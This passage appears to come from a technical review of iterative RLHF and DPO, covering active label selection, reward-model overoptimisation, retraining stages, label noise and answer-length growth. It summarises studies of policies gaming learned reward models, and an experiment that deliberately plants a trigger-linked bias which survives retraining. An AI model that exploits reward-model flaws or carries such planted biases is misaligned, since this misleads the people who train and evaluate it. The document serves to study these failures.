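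Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 versions predicts the probability that the first answer in a pair wins, and the method requests a label for the pair whose predictions vary most. If all the versions predict 50%, the simulator may be equally likely to choose either answer, but the variance is zero and the label can't favour one version over another. If half the versions predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the label will be evidence against one of the halves.

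In one example, the task was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The response pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". Random selection would sometimes pick the low-variance pair for labelling.

### How much of the saving comes from staging?

The tenfold saving comes from comparing the guided method with offline RLHF, so it combines the effects of every difference between them. Periodic and online RLHF help to separate these effects. Both did better than offline RLHF with the same number of labels, but neither closed the gap to the guided method, according to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the experiment in the newsletter The Weekly Salt.

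Periodic RLHF could not have reduced the number of labels tenfold with this schedule. Its first 25,600 labels are all for the SFT policy's answers, as in offline RLHF, and the guided method had already matched the full offline run by then. If periodic RLHF updates the policy only at the end of each period, the first policy trained on fresh answers appears after 51,200 labels. The largest possible saving against 200,000 labels is then about fourfold.

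Online RLHF is a better test of staging at small numbers of labels, because it updates more than 300 times before reaching 20,000 labels. It still did worse than the guided method, so frequent updates alone reduced the number of labels needed by less than tenfold. The remaining difference mostly reflects guided querying, but part of it may come from the guided method's more flexible reward model, which was a small neural network rather than the single linear layer used in online RLHF. The regret theorems are consistent with a benefit from guided querying, since their guarantees for unguided sampling become very weak when β is small.

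### The collapse of earlier online methods

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. The DeepMind researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. If the signal is +0.4 for the better answer in a pair and −0.4 for the worse, a nudge of 0.05 changes these to +0.45 and −0.35, so training pushes up the better answer slightly more than it pushes down the worse one.

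*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a mechanism that could explain the collapse. Take rewards of +1 and −1, and let μ be the distribution from which the training answers come. For a bad answer y, the objective then contains the term

−μ(y) · log π(y)

which has no upper limit. Reducing the answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% raises −log π(y) by 2.3, and every further tenfold reduction raises it by the same amount again. If the answers come from the current policy, a bad answer soon stops appearing and the pressure ends. If they come from a different distribution, the pressure continues, and the network's outputs can become so extreme that the policy breaks down.

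A constant c added to every signal adds this to the gradient:

c · E_{y∼μ}[∇ log π(y)]

When μ is the current policy, the expectation is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. Otherwise the term is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the training answers, so it keeps the policy close to them. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same effect for a related method that shifts the baseline REINFORCE subtracts from each reward. In the DeepMind algorithm, the policy has only just written the training answers, but they are the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 and so are not typical of it. The nudge can therefore still have this effect.

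Neither paper analysed the DeepMind algorithm, and policies can get worse for other reasons. The nudge may also limit what the policy can learn from bad answers because, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, remedies of this kind work by partly ignoring them.

### The thousandfold projection

The DeepMind researchers also projected that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline RLHF with 1 billion. They fitted each method's win rate w after n labels with the curve

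w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants for that method. Each tenfold increase in labels divides the share of lost comparisons by 10^b. If b is larger for the guided method, its advantage grows with the number of labels.

A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at 1 million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the guided method as for offline RLHF. The projection is sensitive to this ratio. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold, and if b were the same for both methods, the saving would stay tenfold. For the projection to hold, the offline curve would also have to keep its shape up to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment.

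Even the measured saving depends on simulated judges. The Weekly Salt notes that the study used a single simulator and no new human labels. People are less consistent than a simulator, and they may disagree most on the unusual pairs that the guided method tends to select.

### Other studies of guided queries

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report that well-chosen pairs can match standard preference datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The answers in each pair come from a fixed pool of 30 open-weight models, and a large language model supplies the labels. The reward model improves from batch to batch, but the policy being trained never generates the answers. The saving therefore comes from choosing which pairs to label rather than from sampling answers from an updated policy.

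Their best rules differ from DeepMind's. One of them, DeltaUCB, picks the pair in which one answer has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. Suppose the reward model scores one pair of answers at 2 and 0, each give or take 0.2, and another pair at 0 and 0, each give or take 1. The first answer's chance of winning is between 83% and 92% in the first pair, and between 12% and 88% in the second. DeltaUCB picks the first pair because 92% is higher than 88%, while a rule based only on uncertainty picks the second because its range is wider. In these experiments, DeltaUCB and a similar rule gave better results than the uncertainty rule.

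The two findings may be compatible. In DPO, the policy trains directly on the labelled pairs, so a clear difference in quality within each pair is useful. The DeepMind method uses labels to improve the reward model, which then finds pairs with large differences for the policy to train on.

*PILAF* (2025) tested a sampling rule that accounts for how the policy differs from its reference. The rule has no effect in the first round of iterative DPO, because the policy and reference are the same model. In the second round, it reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training, and therefore fewer labels.

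The clearest negative result comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which compared active selection with random pairs in online DPO, using the same number of labels and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection had no consistent advantage. With GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy beat the SFT policy in 85.1% of comparisons after training on random pairs, and in 66.4% after training on actively selected pairs.

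Active selection helped when training was prone to collapse. With one reward model as the judge, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy when trained on random pairs, and essentially none with active selection. A few collapsed runs caused the large average loss.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which was very different from DeepMind's. It chose prompts on which the policy's answers were unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward. These are the pairs whose outcome the policy already predicts most confidently. The random baseline was also fully online. The result is therefore evidence against one form of guided querying, but not against the benefit of fresh answers.

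Another way to save human labels is to leave the easy pairs to an AI model. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. Where the reward model's scores fitted the labels poorly, GPT-4o had often made a mistake, so people labelled those pairs first. The researchers then retrained the reward model and repeated the process. With human labels for 6% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. A policy trained with DPO on the resulting labels won 58.1% of comparisons with the SFT policy, compared with 55.7% when people labelled every pair and 52.5% when they labelled the same number of pairs chosen at random. The researchers think their policy beat the fully human-labelled one because their method filters out noisy pairs.

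### The same labels in more stages

In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) varied the number of labelling phases while keeping the total number of labels at about 10,000 per task. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy and used a reward model both to supply the labels and to judge the results. Their method, BPO, is online DPO with a moving reference policy. With a single phase, it is the same as offline DPO. The table shows win rates against human-written reference texts.

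| Method | Labelling phases | Reference | TL;DR summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1 | Fixed | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| BPO | 2 | Moving | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| Online DPO | Every training step | Fixed | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO | Every training step | Moving | 89.5% | 93.5% |

Training took 625 steps for summaries and 150 for helpfulness. A single extra phase gave 47% of BPO's total gain on summaries and 61% on helpfulness, so the rest was spread over hundreds of further phases.

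The moving reference accounts for some of these gains. On summaries, labelling at every step raised the win rate by 5.2 points with a fixed reference and by 17.5 with a moving one. Every run used β = 0.1, so part of the moving reference's advantage may come from a weaker overall KL penalty. The offline results also varied between random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 4.4 points.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided a fixed number of human labels between rounds of reward-model training. Several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over requesting all the labels at once. Halving the size of each round brought no clear further benefit, and they recommend about two rounds. The answers were fixed, so only the choice of pairs changed between rounds.

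Refreshing the sampling policy more often does not reliably help either. On AlpacaEval 2, Lanchantin and colleagues measured a win rate of 78.7% when they refreshed it every 5 updates, slightly below the 81.6% when they refreshed it every 10. Very short stages can even do harm. In *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025), starting a new stage after every 5% of the dataset made training unstable, while starting one after every 20% gave the policy time to learn from each stage. That method estimates gradients without backpropagation, so the same percentages may not apply to other methods.

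### The cost in compute and time

Staging saves money only if the extra stages cost less than the labels they save. If five stages need 25,000 labels where one stage needs 50,000, and each label costs $1, staging saves $25,000 on labels. It is then cheaper overall if the four additional stages average less than $6,250 each in generation, retraining and staff time.

Generating answers is not necessarily the main expense. The DeepMind online algorithm generates 2,048 answers for every 64 labels, or 32 per label, so 20,000 labels require 640,000 answers. Offline RLHF with 200,000 labels needs 400,000 answers just for the comparisons, and more to optimise the policy.

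Actively selecting which pairs to label can take more computing time than choosing them at random. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, one cycle of labelling and training took 9 seconds with random pairs and 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long. They conclude that small gains would hardly justify this. Their objection is strong when an AI judge supplies the labels, because those are cheap, but weaker with human annotators. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, the extra 172 seconds on one GPU costs about 19 cents, which may be less than a single careful human comparison.

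Waiting for annotators is harder to avoid. The guided method reached 20,000 labels in about 313 batches, and each batch needed the policy trained on the previous one. If annotation and updating took 15 minutes per batch, the run would last 78 hours and need annotators available throughout. If each batch took a day, the run would last most of a year. Xu, Li and colleagues therefore consider labelling at every step potentially infeasible with human annotators. One-shot training can send out all its pairs at once, and a two-stage run has to wait only once more. Weekly cycles like Anthropic's and Meta's keep the delay manageable, but each week's comparisons come from policies that have not yet been trained on that week's labels.

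## Does retraining the reward model stop the policy from overfitting to it?

Retraining the reward model on the policy's newest answers greatly reduces overoptimisation but does not end it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found that training in four stages prevented the collapse in quality that occurred with a single stage, but most of the improvement came in the first three. Some of the benefit came from fresh answers and some from having more labels, but their experiment does not show exactly how much came from each.

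### The one-shot pattern

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move before its reward model misleads it. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the labels, and reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from them. When a 1.2-billion-parameter policy trained against one of these with PPO, its gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the learned reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL from the SFT policy, the gain in gold score followed the curve

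R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at e times that distance. Since KL is d², a policy that goes 7.4 times as far in KL as the peak has lost everything it gained.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before its gold score fell. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. One pass over four times as many labels helped substantially, but making four passes over the same labels instead of one made no difference. A KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, as early stopping would, but did not improve the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

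DPO has no separate reward model, but its policies show the same rise and fall in quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths. With a weak penalty, the policies peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The curve from Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, which were judged by GPT-4. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, and its implicit reward depended most heavily on length. Rafailov and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to the loss, which doesn't fully constrain the policy on responses outside the dataset. In a toy problem with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability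 to sequences that matched neither answer.

More recently, Aouad and colleagues tested their model's prediction that the achievable gain grows as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the best gold score followed the prediction closely as M rose from 600 to 300,000. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training one, and left collecting new labels during optimisation to future work.

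### What the curve predicts for several stages

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict the effect of retraining. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. The total gain is then

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

which is b·d·log k more than a single stage gives over the same distance. If every stage stops at its own peak, k stages gain k times as much as one. That cannot go on for ever, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the stages become very short.

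The prediction assumes that the distances add up across stages. In the three-response example they nearly do. The two stages of 0.25 and 0.28 nats have square roots of 0.50 and 0.53, which sum to 1.03, and the square root of the actual total, 1.11 nats, is 1.05. The prediction also assumes that a and b stay the same, so each new reward model has to be as reliable around an improved policy as the first was around the SFT policy. This is more doubtful, because Anthropic's reward models ranked good answers less accurately than ordinary ones.

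### Four stages with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining directly. In each stage, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better one. A 70-million-parameter reward model (160 million in some runs) learned from these labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy then trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Nearly every configuration had eight random seeds, and one had four.

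The KL penalty was very weak. With β = 0.0001, a policy 200 nats from its reference lost only 0.02 of reward, so preventing overfitting depended almost entirely on the quality of the reward model.

The researchers varied the preference data, the reward function and the policy's starting weights.

| Choice | Option | What stage k uses |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest | The 1,000 newest comparisons |
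| | Pooled | All k × 1,000 comparisons so far |
| | Sampled | An equal share from every stage, 1,000 in total |
| Reward function | Latest | The newest reward model |
| | Mean | The average score from all k reward models |
| | Minimum | The lowest score from all k reward models |
| | Weight average | One model whose parameters are the average of all k |
| Starting weights | SFT | The SFT policy |
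| | Latest | The policy from the previous stage |
| | Interpolated | A point between the previous stage's starting and final weights |

They first compared the three data options, always using the latest reward model and restarting from the SFT policy. In the first stage, the gold score fell steeply beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth stage, it stayed positive at the same distances with all three options. Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second stage. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest data. Including every prompt exactly once in a sample helped only a little.

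With pooled data, the learned reward and the gold score moved closer together at each stage, and the policy earned more gold reward for the same KL. Most methods improved little after the third stage. Every combination of options still left some overoptimisation after the fourth stage.

### A mismatch that average scores hide

A reward model can be accurate on average but wrong about the answers it rates highest, which are the ones that training favours. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores on 2,000 held-out prompts.

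They first rescaled both reward functions to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a difference in units would not count as a disagreement. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which rests on a measure of similarity between two scores:

s(u,v) = exp(−(u − v)²/(2ℓ²))

This is 1 when the scores are equal and close to 0 when they are far apart compared with the width ℓ. The squared MMD is

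average s(gold, gold) + average s(learned, learned) − 2 · average s(gold, learned)

If the two distributions are the same, scores from different models are on average as similar as scores from the same model, and the result is zero.

Suppose the gold model scores half the answers −1 and half +1, while the learned model scores 80% of them −0.5 and 20% of them +2. Both sets of scores have mean 0 and variance 1, but only the learned model scores a small group far above the rest. With ℓ = 1, the average kernel value is 0.568 within the gold scores, 0.694 within the learned scores and 0.545 between the two sets, so the squared MMD is 0.17.

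In each stage of the experiment, the MMD fell at first as the policy, restarted from the SFT weights, moved towards the kind of answers on which the reward model had trained. The MMD rose again once the policy went past them, and it rose fastest in the first stage. The reward models therefore still became unreliable at high KL, even when the average scores had moved closer together.

MMD also ignores which answer gets which score. Suppose the gold model scored half the answers +1 and half −1, and the learned model reversed every score. The two distributions would match and the MMD would be zero, although the models disagreed about every answer. MMD therefore works best alongside the gold score.

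### Restarting and continuing

Restarting from the SFT policy was the most reliable option. It discards the previous stage's policy training, but also any bad behaviour the policy learned from a faulty reward model.

Policies that continued from the latest weights did not recover from early overoptimisation. They got worse again in the second stage, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same sampled data but restarted from the SFT weights improved at every stage. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the loss of variety that comes with long optimisation. The new labels may also have been less useful, because if nearly all of a policy's answers share a fault, both answers in a new pair usually have it, and comparing them reveals little about it.

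Interpolation is a compromise. The starting weights for stage k are

start_k = (1 − η) · start_{k−1} + η · final_{k−1}

where η = 1 means continuing from the latest policy and η = 0 means going back to the previous starting point. On average, interpolated policies improved steadily, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. The larger reward model helped interpolation considerably, probably because its policies were less damaged to begin with.

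Continuing from the previous stage's policy is less risky if each stage ends before the policy collapses. In Dong and colleagues' iterative DPO, with β = 0.1, continuing did no worse than restarting. Ackermann and colleagues also continued, using a KL penalty 500 times as strong as Wolf and colleagues', and their policies usually kept improving. The case for restarting is therefore strongest when the KL penalty is weak or a stage runs for too long.

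This also limits how well the experiment can test Gao and colleagues' prediction. Their formula describes a policy that continues from stage to stage and stops each time before it passes the peak. Wolf and colleagues' continuing policies passed the peak in the first stage, and their restarting policies began each stage from zero distance.

### Combining several reward models

Ensembles of reward models were first used to reduce overfitting in one-shot training. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They treated disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty, as in DeepMind's guided method, but lowered the scores of disputed answers instead of requesting labels for them.

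Suppose three reward models score one answer 1, 1 and 7, and all score another answer 2. Ranking by the mean puts the first answer ahead, 3 to 2, because of a single high score. Ranking by the minimum puts the second ahead, 2 to 1. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 0.5, the first answer gets 3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1 and the second stays at 2, so the second again ranks higher.

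When Coste and colleagues used these rules to select the best of up to 12,500 sampled answers, the minimum and variance rules eliminated overoptimisation, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. The mean still overoptimised with the flipped labels. With PPO, the minimum and variance rules also needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and the policy then improved much less.

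Each reward model in Wolf and colleagues' ensembles came from a different stage and had trained on a different policy's answers. The older models had not trained on answers like the current policy's, and taking the mean keeps part of their errors. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the combined rewards did about as well as the latest model alone, and worse than a single model trained on the pooled data from all stages. With 160-million-parameter models, the mean and the minimum came close to pooling by the fourth stage. Pooling is simpler because the policy needs scores from only one reward model during training, but retraining that model takes longer at every stage.

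### Fresh labels or more labels?

Pooling gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons, while the first had 1,000. The other two data options kept the number at 1,000 and still prevented the collapse, so fresh answers were enough to avoid the worst of the overoptimisation. Sampling, which draws on all four policies, was only slightly better than using the latest data, so pooling's further advantage probably came mostly from having more labels.

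The experiment does not test a single stage with 4,000 labels on the SFT policy's answers. That omission matters because the first stage may be an unusually weak baseline. It used 1,000 comparisons, while Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance. The threshold may differ in Wolf and colleagues' setting, but one-shot training with four times the labels would probably have done better than their first stage.

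Other experiments suggest how much extra labels would help. In the curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons raises the peak by about a quarter of the total rise between 600 and 300,000. That would be a worthwhile gain, though their models were larger and their prompts different. But more labels on the SFT policy's answers do not eliminate overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model, 46,000 comparisons and, for one of their reward models, the same 70-million-parameter base. Policies still overoptimised a single reward model unless the KL penalty was strong. In Anthropic's controlled test, data from several policies also gave better results when the number of labels was about the same.

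The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues uses no new labels. After three stages on the summarisation task, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy won 89.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries, compared with 80.5% after ordinary PPO. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy won 79.8%, compared with 64.9% after one-shot RL. To allow for the method's moving reference policy, the researchers also tried ordinary PPO with a range of weaker KL penalties. This helped, but none of the penalties they tried matched the staged method. Some of the benefit of training in stages therefore doesn't depend on new answers or new labels.

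### Faults that survive retraining

The closest larger test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave a less encouraging result. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy so that its good answers to prompts containing "can you" tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Between answers with similar content, it usually preferred the one without "AI", but the answers with "AI" were generally better, so only the winner mentioned "AI" in 41% of the preference pairs and only the loser did in 0.1%. The reward model learned to reward the word, and one stage of PPO raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to nearly 100%.

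Hahm and colleagues then retrained for five stages, pooling the data and restarting the policy each time, as Wolf and colleagues recommend. The second and third stages amplified the policy's use of the word as much as the first. The fourth amplified it more slowly, and only the fifth largely stopped the amplification. Because the trained policy used the word in almost every answer, both answers in a new pair usually contained it. These pairs did not train the reward model to penalise the word, but they gradually diluted the old pairs that had trained it to reward the word. The policy's win rate also rose more slowly in the fifth stage, so removing the bias reduced the gain in quality.

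Averaging the weights of several reward models did not help either. The word still appeared in nearly 100% of answers, because every model had learned the same association from the same labels. An ensemble can expose only errors that its members don't share. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the association into the policy, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces one as strong.

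Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can even reinforce a reward model's errors. A small example shows how the policy can go wrong although every label is accurate. Suppose the true quality of an answer of length x is 4x − x², which is highest at x = 2, and the reward model can only multiply length by a number φ. If all the current answers have length x and people score them correctly, the best fit is

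φ = (4x − x²)/x = 4 − x

The policy starts at x = 1, where the quality is 3 and φ = 3. The reward model favours longer answers, so the policy lengthens them a little, and the reward model is fitted again. At x = 2 the quality reaches its maximum of 4, but φ is still 2, so the reward model still favours longer answers and the policy keeps lengthening them. It stops at x = 4, where φ = 0 and the quality has fallen to 0. Without retraining, φ would have stayed at 3 and the answers would have grown without limit. Retraining limits the loss of quality here, but the policy still ends up worse than it began.

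The policy overshoots because it treats φ as fixed, although its own answers will change φ at the next retraining. Gauthier and colleagues prove that a policy that took this into account would maximise

r(x,y) + ⟨g, I(x,y)⟩

where x is again the prompt and y the response. The vector I(x,y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when this response gets slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the policy's average reward. In the example, the fixed reward model pushes the length upwards with strength 4 − x, and the extra term contributes −x. The total, 4 − 2x, is exactly the slope of the true quality and is zero at x = 2.

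The overshoot depends on a very crude reward model. If the reward model could also add a constant, it could learn from answers of slightly different lengths that quality stops improving at x = 2. Comparisons between such answers would have the same effect, because constants cancel in a comparison. Gauthier and colleagues extend their theory to pairwise comparisons, where a reward model can be too simple in other ways. In their small neural-network experiments, the collapse was most likely when the reward model could not represent true quality. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, adding their correction also gave better answers than standard iterative RLHF. This shows that standard retraining can be improved, but not that it is worse than keeping the reward model frozen.

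A reward model can stop changing and still be bad. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model "performatively stable" if it stays the same when retrained on people's labels of answers from the policy trained against it. In the length example, φ = 0 is stable in this sense, yet the answers are as bad as they have ever been. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO does not generally meet this condition. For instance, with β = 0.0001, raising one answer's reward by 0.001 makes it 22,000 times as likely relative to the others under the optimal policy.

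## Why do later stages sometimes make the policy worse, and what helps?

Faults from earlier stages carry over into later ones. Updating the reference policy between stages preserves the effect of wrong labels, answers tend to become longer and less varied, and the DPO loss can make good answers less likely as well as bad ones. Researchers have found remedies for all of these problems, some of which work by slowing how fast the policy moves away from its starting point. Much of the evidence comes from single runs or one small model.

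### Label noise and the moving reference

With a moving reference, the policy reflects the sum of all the rewards it has trained on, so an error from the first stage remains in the final policy. Random label flips do not favour any kind of answer, so with unlimited labels they would only make each preference look weaker. But a prompt often supplies just one pair per stage, and a policy that fits a flipped pair learns the wrong preference for that prompt. If 10% of labels are wrong and every stage uses the same prompts, about 27% of prompts will have had at least one wrong label after three stages.

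In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue measured the effect on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. The first round used 12,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Before each of the next two rounds, the current policy generated new answers to the training prompts, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. Fu and Xue flipped 10% of the labels at random in every round, used β = 0.1, and made each policy the reference for the next.

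With GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, the policy beat the SFT policy in 56.8% of comparisons after the first round, 61.5% after the second and 59.7% after the third. The 1.8-point fall could be due to chance, given 1,000 test prompts, but other measures fell more clearly. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a different dataset, the win rate dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%. The average score from the reward model that had labelled the pairs fell almost back to the SFT policy's level.

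Fu and Xue propose merging the earlier policies into a single reference. If θ_t stands for the policy's parameters after round t, the parameters of the next reference are

θ_ref = Σ α_t · θ_t

where the weights α_t are positive and sum to one. To choose them, the method freezes all the policies and minimises

−E[log σ(β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))] − λ·H(α)

on the preference pairs. The first term favours a merged policy that gives winning answers more probability than losing ones. H(α) is the entropy of the weights, −Σ α_t log α_t, which is largest when they are equal. Without it, the weights collapsed onto a single policy and the final win rate was 63.0%. With λ = 0.1 it was 68.4%, and with λ = 0.5, which made the weights nearly equal, it was 64.8%.

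A simplified case shows why merging dilutes old errors. It assumes that averaging parameters has the same effect as averaging log-probabilities, which is roughly true for small changes, and that the reference weights the SFT policy and every later policy equally. After three rounds, the first round's reward counts half as much as the last one's, and the second round's counts a third as much. With the latest policy as the reference, all three would count fully. Merging also makes the policy move less, because the three contributions add up to 1.83 instead of 3.

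The table shows win rates against the SFT policy for different shares of flipped labels. Both methods use the SFT policy as the reference in the first round, so their results are the same in that round.

| Labels flipped | Round 1, both | Latest policy as reference, round 2 | Latest policy as reference, round 3 | Merged reference, round 2 | Merged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
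| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

With 10% of labels flipped, a simple average of the policies reached 62.4% in the second round and 63.7% in the third. This prevented the fall but gained less than the learned weights. Another method, rDPO, corrects the loss for the expected rate of flipped labels and reached 65.9%.

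When half the labels are flipped, they contain no information, and every policy stays near 50%. At 70%, most labels are wrong, so merging can only slow the decline. Merging helped even with no flipped labels, where ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round. It added 6.9 points by the third round, not much less than the 8.7 points it added with 10% flipped, so limiting the effect of flipped labels can't be its only benefit. The merged reference also makes the overall KL penalty stronger, and a run with a larger β or a fixed reference would have shown how much that contributed. The results come from one small model and one training dataset.

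### Habits that reinforce themselves

A consistent bias in the labels can grow faster than random noise. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a mild trait, such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated cycles of DPO. In each cycle, the winning answers came from the latest policy and the losing ones from the initial model, which imitates users who always prefer the newest version.

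The labels in this experiment record only which policy wrote an answer. The reward that fits them exactly is log(π_latest(y|x)/π_initial(y|x)), so training rewards whatever the latest policy does more often than the initial one. When each cycle continued from the previous weights, with the previous policy as the reference, the trait usually persisted or grew, and in some runs it became extreme. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

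With exact optimisation, restarting would not have helped, because at β = 0.1 one cycle would multiply the log ratio by 10 with a restart and by 11 without one. Restarting probably worked because a short training run can move the policy only a limited distance, and these distances add up when training continues without restarts.

The losing answers also matter. When Roe and colleagues left them out and trained other models just to imitate documents written by their predecessors, restarting each time, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

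### Longer answers at every stage

People and reward models tend to prefer longer answers even when the quality is the same, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). If the longer answer in a pair usually wins, DPO makes the policy more verbose. The next stage then samples from this policy, and its longer answers tend to win again.

Training on the policy's own answers may worsen the growth in answer length. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, compared two single rounds of DPO that used the same prompts and ranking model. Answers averaged 1,623 characters after training on other models' responses and 2,198 after training on the policy's own. They suggest that two answers from one policy are often too similar for the ranking model to rank reliably, and that forcing the policy to separate them distorts training.

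Answers can grow much longer over successive stages. In the experiments of Tsai and colleagues, the Mistral policy's average answer grew from 1,375 characters to 2,424, 5,365 and 7,506 over three stages. Its win rate against GPT-4o kept rising, but its win rate against an older version of GPT-4 fell from 40.2% to 37.9% in the last stage. The Llama policy's answers grew much less, from 2,237 to 3,786 characters, although about 5% of them ended at or near the generation limit. These are single runs, and the instructions for rating answers set no limit on length.

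Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a penalty that *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had developed for a single round. It adds the difference in length to the DPO loss:

−log σ( β·m + α·(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

where m is the usual difference between the two log ratios, |y| is the number of tokens and α = 0.02. At the start of a stage with a moving reference, m is zero, and without the penalty every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. If the winner is 50 tokens longer than the loser, the penalty lowers the weight to 0.27. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, it raises the weight to 0.73. The policy therefore learns most from short answers that win.

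The table compares a 7-billion-parameter policy after one round of DPO with the same policy after three rounds. The length-adjusted win rate estimates how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One-shot DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
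| Iterative DPO | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without the penalty, answers grew from about 1,400 to 5,600 characters. The extra stages nearly doubled the raw AlpacaEval win rate but lowered the scores on the other two benchmarks. With the penalty, answers averaged about 2,000 characters and MT-Bench improved, though one-shot DPO remained ahead on Arena-Hard. The penalised policy solved 65.8% of school mathematics problems, down from 72.0% before preference training. Liu and colleagues did not report this test for iterative DPO without the penalty, so the decline may come from the penalty or from the extra training.

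The benefit of penalizing length depends on the setting. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), subtracting a length penalty from the reward shortened iterative DPO's answers by only 1%, while adding a length term to the loss shortened them by 6%. Another approach divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as a way to stop length from affecting the loss.

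### Less varied answers

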